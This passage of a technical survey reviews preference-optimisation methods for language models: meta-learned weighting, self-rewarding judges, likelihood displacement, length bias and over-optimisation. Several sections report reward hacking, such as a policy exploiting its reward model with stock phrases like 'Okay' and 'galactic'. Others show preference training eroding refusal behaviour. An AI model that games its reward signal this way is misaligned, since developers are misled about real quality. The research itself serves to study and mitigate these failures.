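The method is also sensitive to its confidence threshold. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the win rate was 54.6% at a threshold of 0.55, 61.6% at 0.60 and 50.9% at 0.70. This range is wider than PACMR-DPO's lead over Dr. DPO. Oddly, clean labels did worse than no labels at the lowest noise level. Qu and colleagues suggest that their small clean set may not have been representative, which would be a problem for any method that depends on such a set.

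### Choosing between old pairs and new ones

A correctly labeled pair can still be of little use, for example because another model wrote both responses and the policy would never write anything like them. Fresh responses from the policy avoid this problem but take time to generate and score. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaAPO, a method that learns when fresh responses are worth generating.

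Its weighting network has a single input, the policy's score on the old pair, $\ell^{\text{old}} = \log\sigma(\hat\Delta_\theta)$. This is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so it is close to zero when the policy strongly agrees with the label and very negative when it disagrees. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and outputs a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Training then goes as follows:

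1. For each old pair, MetaAPO generates new responses with probability $1-w$. A pair with a weight of 0.3 has a 70% chance of being selected.
2. The policy writes eight responses to each selected prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair.
3. The policy trains on both pairs, with weight $w$ on the old pair's DPO loss and $1-w$ on the new pair's. Old pairs that were not selected drop out of that round.
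4. Every eight steps, the policy stays fixed while the network trains on the recent batches. Then the policy resumes.

The network minimises the same weighted loss as the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\ell^{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,\ell^{\text{new}}\big]$$

Its gradient is $(\ell^{\text{new}} - \ell^{\text{old}})$ times the gradient of $w$, so training shifts weight toward whichever pair the policy already ranks more confidently. If the implicit reward gap is −0.8 on the old pair and 0.4 on the new one, the scores are −1.17 and −0.51. Lowering $w$ from 0.5 to 0.2 then cuts the loss from 0.84 to 0.64 without changing the policy.

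MetaAPO therefore lacks the main feature of bilevel optimisation. It doesn't measure whether a training step would improve anything else, and its network uses no held-out data. The network measures how well the policy fits each pair rather than how much the policy would learn from it, although Yang and colleagues call it an "alignment gap estimator".

It still works well. The training data was UltraFeedback, and the reward model was trained on the same dataset, so it added no outside judgments.

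| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: AlpacaEval 2 / Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B: AlpacaEval 2 / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.2 / 28.9 | 36.8 / 49.0 |
| SimPO | 38.2 / 37.8 | 40.8 / 54.6 |
| Online DPO | 40.0 / 38.0 | 46.6 / 53.7 |
| PPO | 40.5 / 40.8 | 44.3 / 55.1 |
| MetaAPO | 43.2 / 43.9 | 47.7 / 58.4 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. MetaAPO generated and scored new responses for about 58% as many prompts as online DPO. The whole run took 186 minutes on eight H100 chips, compared with 395 for online DPO and 936 for PPO. This saves computation rather than human effort, because a reward model does the scoring.

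Yang and colleagues then replaced parts of the method, using the Llama model:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Prompts with new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.2 | 43.9 | 58% |
| New responses for a random half | 38.5 | 37.3 | 50% |
| New responses when the score is below a fixed threshold | 42.9 | 40.7 | 53% |
| New responses for every prompt | 42.0 | 40.2 | 100% |
| Equal weights on old and new pairs | 37.7 | 39.2 | 67% |
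| Fixed formula instead of the network | 40.5 | 38.3 | 61% |

The weights in the loss matter more than the learned choice of prompts. On AlpacaEval, a fixed threshold chooses prompts almost as well, while using equal weights lowers the score by 5.5 points. Learning the weighting function instead of fixing it raises the score by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.6 on Arena-Hard.

### Weights over several goals

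Developers also have to weigh goals against each other, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They usually add up several rewards with fixed weights, $\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)$. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to choose the weights for each prompt.

The network reads the prompt and outputs weights that add up to one. A small layer turns these into a vector and adds it to the language model's last hidden state, which shifts the probabilities of the next token. The model answers the prompt, one reward model per goal scores the answer, and the top 70% of answers become data for SFT. That is the inner step. In the outer step, the network learns weights that make those answers more probable, and that also stay close to a set of reference weights:

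$$\tilde w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, an answer that scores 2 for helpfulness, 1 for harmlessness and 0 for humour has reference weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. These weights reflect the answer's strengths rather than what the prompt called for, so an answer that was funny but harmful would teach the network to give humour a high weight on that prompt. The weights also depend on the scale of each reward model.

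Xu and colleagues found evidence of this weakness themselves when they used the reference weights directly in place of the network's and got worse results than with random weights. The full method did better than both. On dialogue, its models offered better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than three earlier methods, and on summaries they roughly matched the best of the three. After training, users can set the weights themselves, which may be more useful than having a network predict them.

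### Who vouches for the outer objective?

Learned weights can only be as good as the objective they are optimized for, and the methods differ greatly in where that objective comes from.

| Method | Outer objective | Source of its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Aligner, Diagnose Thyself | Loss on a small clean dataset | Whoever checked the labels |
| MetaPO | Loss on 3% of the training data | The same annotators as the training data |
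| PACMR-DPO | Same preference after translating the prompt | The policy itself |
| MetaAPO | The policy's own training loss | The old labels and a reward model trained on them |
| Meta-Aligner | Training loss and match to reward scores | The reward models |

MetaPO loses its advantage over FocalPO as its validation labels get noisier. When Li, Zhou and Zhao corrupted 10% of the labels, the raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.6% to 50.9%. At 20% it fell to 49.8%, the same as FocalPO, which uses a fixed formula and no validation set. Real preference data may well be this noisy, so a developer who can't check the validation labels may gain nothing from learning the weights.

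Random errors are also easier to handle than consistent bias, because they tend to cancel out. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a validation set taken from the same data will have the same bias, and pairs that teach the policy to ramble will gain weight. Translating the prompt doesn't help either, since a policy that always prefers the longer answer will prefer it in both versions. PACMR-DPO can detect inconsistent preferences but not a consistent error like this one. I think a few hundred pairs checked by people who know the annotators' habits would help more than a better weighting network, but none of these experiments tests that.

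### Learning a starting point instead

Meta-learning can also mean finding a model that adapts quickly to a new task. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, do this for languages with few preference pairs. Their method, MAML-DPO, treats each language $\tau$ as a task and looks for parameters that work well after one step of DPO training on it:

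$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\tau);\,\tau\big)\Big]$$

This method also has an inner and an outer step, but the outer step changes the policy's starting parameters, and every example keeps the same weight. To first order, the objective is the ordinary loss minus $\alpha$ times the dot product of two gradients from the same language, one from the inner step and one from fresh outer examples. The other methods use this dot product to set example weights, while here it favours starting parameters at which different samples of a language give gradients that point in the same direction.

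With only 100 pairs in the target language, MAML-DPO raised win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. The choice of source languages hardly mattered, as training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi prepared a model for French about as well as training on four Romance languages. The advantage shrinks with more target-language data. With 40,000 French pairs, the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model won 71.4% of comparisons after MAML-DPO, compared with 73.7% after ordinary training on all the source languages together and then DPO on French.

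### Models that judge their own answers

A developer can also try to improve the judge that produces the labels, rather than adjust how much each label counts. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had one model write several answers to each prompt, grade them out of five against a written rubric, and train with DPO on its best and worst answers. The new model then repeats the process. With Llama 2 70B as the starting model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% after the first round of training to 20.4% after the third. However, the average answer also more than doubled in length, and AlpacaEval's judge favours long answers.

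Self-rewarding trains the model to answer, but it has no direct training signal for judging. If the judge stops improving, so will the labels. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same answer and says which is better. The same model plays all three roles, and each round produces two kinds of preference pair:

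1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one 11 times. The average of the grades is the answer's score.
2. For the answering pairs, the chosen response is the shortest of the answers with scores near the top, and the rejected one comes from the bottom. If scores run from 2.0 to 4.5 and the tolerance is a fifth of that range, any answer scoring 4.0 or more can be chosen.
3. For the judging pairs, the method picks answers whose 11 grades disagree most. The meta-judge compares their judgments two at a time, in both orders, and an Elo rating, as used in chess, combines the results. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings become the chosen and rejected responses.
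4. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair. After two rounds, it continues on the answering pairs alone.

Four rounds of training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4% and its Arena-Hard score from 20.6% to 29.1%, with almost no increase in answer length. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, so about four of the 16.5 points gained there came from training the judge, and the rest came from the model's ordinary judgments of its own answers.

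No human labelled the new answers. As with reward models trained on their own preference pairs, the model probably improved because it can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. If so, the gain should run out once the model writes as well as it judges.

The meta-judge tended to prefer whichever judgment gave the higher grade, so training on its verdicts pushed the judge's grades toward five out of five. When most answers get top marks, the grades no longer separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge's preferences also depended on the judgments' position and length, so the method compares judgments in both orders and discards some long ones. The trained judge agreed more often with GPT-4, but its improved agreement with human rankings didn't last into the later rounds.

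Later work has mostly looked at why self-judging stalls. *CREAM* (2024) reports that gains for models of around 7 billion parameters can fade after a few rounds, and attributes this to errors building up as each model trains on its own verdicts. It compares the current model's ranking of the answers with the previous model's and softens the labels when the rankings disagree. This consistency check has the same weakness as PACMR-DPO's, since two successive models can share a mistake.

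*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points to another cause. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and the two become so similar that they give DPO little training signal. To fix this, the method takes rejected answers from the original model and chosen ones from a more advanced version. This restores the contrast but does not show whether the judge is right.

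## Effects on training: probabilities, length and over-optimisation

Benchmark scores don't show how training changed the policy's probabilities. A model can get better at separating the chosen response from the rejected one while becoming less likely to write either. It can also drift toward longer answers or exploit the scorer's mistakes. Explicit rewards can help with each of these problems, but only under certain conditions.

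### Why chosen responses become less likely

Write $G_c$ and $G_r$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A DPO step with learning rate $\alpha$ moves the parameters by $\alpha w(G_c - G_r)$, where $w = \beta\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta_\theta)$ is the pair's weight. For a small step, the log-probabilities change by

$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) \approx \alpha w\big(\|G_c\|^2 - G_c\cdot G_r\big), \qquad \delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) \approx \alpha w\big(G_c\cdot G_r - \|G_r\|^2\big)$$

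The first change minus the second is $\alpha w\|G_c - G_r\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step widens the gap and lowers the loss. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $G_c\cdot G_r$ is larger than $\|G_c\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer.

Training on a preference pair can raise the probability of an answer outside the pair. Suppose a model has three possible answers, "Never", "No" and "Yes", and its only training pair marks "No" as better than "Never". The model computes a raw score for each token by taking the dot product of its internal state with a vector stored for that token. Suppose also that training changes only one coordinate of the state, where the token vectors have the values −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". When the coordinate rises by 1, each token's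 raw score changes by its value, which widens the gap between "No" and "Never". Training therefore raises the coordinate, which lowers the scores of both "No" and "Never" and raises the score of "Yes".

| Rise in the coordinate | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" (not in the pair) | DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.668 |
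| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.644 |

The loss falls steadily while the model switches to the opposite of the chosen answer.

The same happens in real models. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

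| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

Displacement was harmless in the last row because the probability moved to answers with the same meaning. It did damage when the two responses were similar, since the difference between two similar vectors may be largely unrelated to what they share.

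In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the chosen response's probability. Many chosen responses lost probability only after a step on a whole dataset, and they attribute these losses to similarities between responses in different pairs. Their findings are compatible with those of Razin and colleagues despite the apparent disagreement, because Razin and colleagues trained for longer and picked pairs of closely related tokens.

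### When preference training undoes safety training

Razin and colleagues also tested for displacement when training models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge labelled each one as a refusal or not. Refusals were ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked pairs with matching labels. DPO on these pairs still lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%.

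The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and probability shifted from both to answers that complied.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states along each response. With $H_c$ and $H_r$ for the two sums, they define the centred hidden embedding similarity as

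$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This score is based on the condition for displacement given above, but uses internal states instead of gradients. On subsets of UltraFeedback, higher scores went with larger falls in the chosen responses' probability, while the edit distance between the two responses barely predicted the fall. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

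The gap between two responses' rewards could help identify such pairs. A safety classifier would give two refusals nearly the same score, so a method that ignores near-ties would barely train on them. But the score has to measure what the developer wants to change, because a scorer that also rewards style might still give the two refusals very different scores.

### The squeezing effect

Pushing down an already unlikely response causes a further problem. One gradient step against a token lowers its raw score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely token gains the most.

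Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01. A training step of size 1 to lower the last token's probability changes the four values to 0.69, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.002. The two middle tokens lose probability although the data contains no evidence against them. If the same step targets the most likely token instead, that token's probability falls to 0.45 and the other three rise.

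*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response cancels the side effect at the first token where the two responses differ. After that token the contexts differ, so nothing offsets the downward push on the rejected response. Offline data makes squeezing more likely because other models often wrote the rejected responses, and the policy may already assign them low probability. The same mechanism can arise in reinforcement learning, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, with a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

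Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect on a small model, Pythia 410M, using 5,000 preference pairs from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9, which makes them about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.4, while that of the model's most confident outputs rose by 5.9. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, an extended SFT stage before DPO, made no difference.

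The effect varies greatly by model and dataset. On the same data, chosen responses fell by 6.2 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but by only 0.06 for LLaMA 7B. On UltraFeedback, they gained probability with LLaMA. Developers therefore have to measure displacement on their own model and data.

### What a reward target can fix

IPO and Distilled DPO set finite targets for the implicit reward gap, which keep it from growing without limit but don't determine either response's probability. In the three-answer example, a squared-error loss with a target gap of 0.1 would be lowest in the last row of the table, where the model answers "Yes" 88% of the time.

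Razin and colleagues' theory of displacement covers IPO and REBEL as well as DPO, and IPO produced similar displacement in their single-prompt experiments.

A finite target limits the damage. The next table gives changes in average log-probability on Pythia. Cal-DPO extends the DPO loss with a fixed target for each response's implicit reward, and Gate-DPO is the method Mouiche and Bahi propose.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Unrelated responses |
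|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |

IPO removed most of the fall in the probability of chosen responses, and Cal-DPO reversed it. Each method sets the same targets for every pair rather than using measured rewards, so the benefit comes from having a target, not from knowing how good each response is.

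A pointwise target based on real scores should do better, because it sets a separate level for each response. Matrenok and colleagues tracked the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses during QRPO training. In their dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. These averages fall on either side of QRPO's threshold at $\beta = 0.1$, so the chosen responses should gain probability and the rejected ones should lose it. Both changes occurred, although the probability of the chosen responses dipped briefly at first.

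At $\beta = 0.01$ or below, both kinds of response lost probability. The targets require this decrease, because the threshold is then at least 0.95 and the average chosen response falls below it. When the reference model had written the training responses, their average probability fell at every $\beta$ tested. A pointwise target therefore controls whether probability rises or falls, but it often requires a fall.

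The target also has to be accurate. At $\beta = 0.1$, overestimating a quantile by 0.1 makes the target probability 2.7 times too high. Even perfect targets cover only the responses in the data, a tiny fraction of what the model could write. Two responses with log-probabilities near −100 could each become ten times more likely and their combined probability would still be negligible. How the model distributes the rest of the probability still depends on how it generalises.

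Nor is a falling probability always a sign of trouble. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain why it is often unavoidable. After SFT on the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Their average implicit reward is then roughly

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

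which drops below zero as soon as the policy changes at all. In their experiments, win rates first rose as this quantity became more negative and then fell. Some displacement came with improvement, and a lot of it came with decline.

### Remedies that need no reward

Developers can also reduce displacement without scores. Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $g$ that depends on how likely the policy already finds that response:

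$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - g\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and training treats $g$ as a constant. When $s = 0.2$, $g$ is 0.99 and the loss is almost the same as DPO's, but when $s = 0.05$, $g$ is 0.08 and training nearly stops pushing down the rejected response's probability. Shrinking the rejected response's term also keeps the loss from levelling off early, so training pushes up the chosen response's probability more strongly.

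MaPPO has the same form, with the reward gap as the multiplier, and Lan and colleagues argue that it reduces squeezing for the same reason. However, MaPPO reduces the penalty on a rejected response when the response is good, while gating reduces it when the policy has already learned to avoid the response.

Gating raised the probability of chosen responses for all four models on both datasets. The evidence that gating produces better text is limited, since Mouiche and Bahi compared responses on only 30 prompts. Gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the comparisons.

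Changing the KL penalty itself is another option. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) replace it with a general measure of difference, the f-divergence:

$$D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f(\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the $f$-divergence with $f(\rho) = \rho\log\rho$. For a suitable $f$, the partition function still cancels, and the implicit reward in the DPO loss becomes $\beta f'(\rho)$.

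Pipano and colleagues show that the resulting loss is compatible with a flawed objective that penalises changes only to the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy for this objective lowers the probability of every response in the data to at most $c$ times its original value, where $c$ is the value of $\rho$ that minimises $f$. For the KL divergence, $c$ is 0.37. Avoiding this decline requires an $f$ whose minimum is at 1 or higher, but they have not proved that this condition is sufficient.

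SquaredPO uses $f(\rho) = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, which has its minimum at 1 and gives an implicit reward of $\beta\log\rho/\rho$. Dividing by $\rho$ makes this reward fall much faster than DPO's as a response becomes less likely. If the chosen response's probability doesn't change, DPO has to cut the rejected response to 14% of its original probability to reach a reward gap of $2\beta$, while SquaredPO only has to cut it to 43%. The implicit reward also peaks at $\rho = 2.7$, so training never favours making a chosen response more than 2.7 times as likely as it was originally.

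On Llama 3 8B, chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

### Length bias

People and AI judges often prefer longer answers, and DPO can amplify this preference. Matrenok and colleagues tested whether using a reward model's actual scores changes this. They had the best Llama model that each of four methods produced on the Magpie-Air dataset answer test prompts. They compared each answer's implicit reward with its length relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Since a policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, a strong correlation between that reward and length means that the policy has learned to favour length itself.

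All four methods used the same reward model, ArmoRM. DPO and SimPO trained only on which response ArmoRM scored higher, and their implicit rewards rose clearly with response length. The implicit rewards of QRPO and REBEL, which trained on numbers computed from the scores, had little relationship with length. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but its implicit rewards correlated just as strongly with length.

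Scores that are unbiased with respect to length can still produce labels that favour longer responses. Suppose the longer response wins six pairs out of ten by 0.10 points each and loses the other four by 0.15. Its average advantage is zero, but it wins 60% of the labels, so a method trained only on the labels will learn to favour length. Matrenok and colleagues similarly conjecture that turning the scores into preferences discards the correction for length.

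The result depends on ArmoRM, whose developers trained it to counteract length bias. A reward model that gives extra points for length would pass this bias on to QRPO and REBEL through its scores. The experiment shows only that these methods preserve a correction already present in the reward.

A weak correlation also doesn't guarantee short answers. For Llama trained on UltraFeedback, the length correction on AlpacaEval 2 lowered QRPO's win rate by 15.8 points, which suggests that its answers were long. It raised DPO's by 5.1 points.

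Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad ones.

### Over-optimisation

Length bias is one case of over-optimisation, which occurs when training keeps improving a proxy for quality, such as a reward model's score, while true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained a second, proxy reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the proxy. Because they could compute the gold score at any time, they could see when it began to fall as the proxy score kept rising.

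DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third preference loss at seven settings of $\beta$. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. A formula from earlier work on online reinforcement learning fitted the curve well:

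$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With weak regularisation, models did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO, which has a finite target, was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. Penalising length didn't solve the problem.

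Newer results follow the same pattern. In the SquaredPO experiments, GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the model before training:

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the starting model. Pipano and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01 and other settings typical for DPO, so tuning them for SquaredPO might improve its results. Explicit scores don't prevent the decline, since QRPO also degraded late in training when $\beta$ was very small.

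Online reinforcement learning against a reward model is still vulnerable to over-optimisation with current models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but quality on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and quality on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

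One remedy has a language model inspect the policy's responses every few steps and write penalties for suspicious patterns, which a judge then applies. Final scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5. Retraining the reward model on the discovered patterns did not stop the policy from exploiting it.

### Does offline training reduce the risk?

Offline training removes one route to over-optimisation. The reward model scores a fixed set of responses, so the policy can't generate thousands of new variations and be rewarded for using a particular word. A habit like using "galactic" could spread only if the original responses already contained the word and the reward model scored them highly.

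But offline training also never scores the new text that the policy drifts toward. Online training does, so a response that the reward model gives a low score loses probability as soon as the policy starts to write it. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated the offline drift in a small artificial environment with a single preference pair, where DPO, IPO and the third loss all moved substantial probability to sequences that never appeared in the data.

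The risk therefore shifts from exploiting the reward model's errors to generalising badly from limited data. Finite targets and a larger $\beta$ reduce the second risk by limiting how far the policy moves. Several rounds of training on fresh responses provide feedback on new text, but also give the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's errors. None of these studies compares online and offline training with the same reward model at the same distance from the reference, so it is unclear which is riskier overall.

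In either case, the training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs reliably predicted win rate. A developer needs a separate measure of quality, and it shouldn't come from the reward model that supplied the training scores.

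## How the methods compare with standard training

Most of the results so far come from researchers introducing a new method, and each group chose its own models, data and settings. A few groups have compared many methods under the same conditions and found that the choice of loss matters much less than those results suggest.

### NVIDIA's controlled experiments

Sun and colleagues studied how well each method optimises a given set of preferences, not whether those preferences are good. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they treated a reward model's scores as the ground truth. They used Nemotron-4-340B-RM both to label the training data and to score the finished models, so methods that use reward gaps received them without error.

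The experiments started from Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both first went through SFT on 100,000 responses from a larger NVIDIA model. The SFT model then wrote several responses to each of 120,000 new prompts from real chatbot users. The one with the highest reward became the chosen response, and a random one became the rejected response. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the SFT model's on 1,024 held-out prompts.

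| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO, two responses per prompt | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO, four responses | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Squared error, two responses | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Squared error, four responses | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| Online RPO, true judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Online REINFORCE leave-one-out, true judge | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Online RPO, learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
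| Online REINFORCE leave-one-out, learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.6 |

Every method beat SFT, but RPO did not beat DPO, even with perfect reward gaps. Squared-error matching did clearly worse than both. Using four responses per prompt instead of two helped only squared-error matching with the 70B model.

A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so it could miss a benefit from knowing the gaps. The average reward reflects the size of a win, but it was no higher with RPO either. At 8B, the DPO model's responses averaged 5.503 and the RPO model's 5.496. At 70B, the averages were 5.805 and 5.774.

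DPO's lead at 70B may be chance, because Sun and colleagues had the budget for only one final run per method at that size. In a separate experiment, what appears to be the same RPO set-up reached 75.9% instead of 78.7%, so repeated runs can differ by about as much as the two methods do. It is also unclear whether every method was tuned equally, because the paper lists the settings searched for RPO, which has two to tune, but lists none for DPO or SimPO.

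Online training with the true judge did better than offline training with the same loss. At 70B, online RPO needed only 13% of the prompts to do so. But this advantage depended on access to the judge. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a new reward model trained on the preference pairs, online training barely improved on SFT. Scores from the new reward model kept rising while scores from the true judge fell. Offline DPO, trained on the same pairs, did far better.

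Swamy and colleagues had found the opposite for summaries, where using a reward model trained on the same pairs as the policy worked better than ordinary DPO. They scored only a single batch of summaries, so the policy may have had fewer chances to exploit the reward model than it would in continuous online training.

Running more rounds of training helped more than changing the loss. In each new round, the latest model wrote fresh responses, the true judge scored them, and training continued with that model as the reference. Three rounds of offline DPO took the 8B model from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%, higher than any single online run. At 70B, three rounds of RPO reached 90.3% offline and 90.1% online. Later rounds also added new prompts, so some of the gain comes from extra data.

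Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training when a strong reward model or an automatic check is available, and repeated offline training when there is enough human labelling. They suggest RPO for both. Their results support this for online training, where RPO was more stable than leave-one-out REINFORCE, but give no reason to prefer RPO to DPO for offline training.

### Other controlled comparisons

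*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compares eight losses that learn from preference pairs without scores. Four are pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO). The other four (NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and aligned SFT) are pointwise, so they separately raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one.

ORPO originally appeared weaker than DPO mostly because of how its developers set up training. Like aligned SFT, it combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had no $\beta$. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave both methods a separate SFT stage, ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Adding and tuning $\beta$ brought another 3.5 points.

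They then tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for every method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%, while SFT alone scored 2.6%. If the type of loss made no difference, all four pairwise methods would outscore the pointwise ones only once in 70 times. The split was the same on Mistral 7B. Scores did not consistently depend on whether a method compared the policy with a reference model or used the odds of a response, $\pi_\theta/(1-\pi_\theta)$.

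With a 3-billion-parameter model, the methods were much closer. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight won more than 90% of comparisons with the reference summaries.

The proposed explanation is that a pointwise loss keeps pushing each score toward its own target even after the pair is ranked correctly, which may use up capacity the model needs for harder pairs. A pairwise loss doesn't change when both responses' scores shift by the same amount, so the policy gains nothing from such a shift. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it doesn't have enough for either approach. Small controlled experiments support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

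Without scores, these four methods raise the probability of every chosen response, including bad ones. QRPO and DRO avoid this, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test them, so the result doesn't show that pointwise methods are worse when they have real scores.

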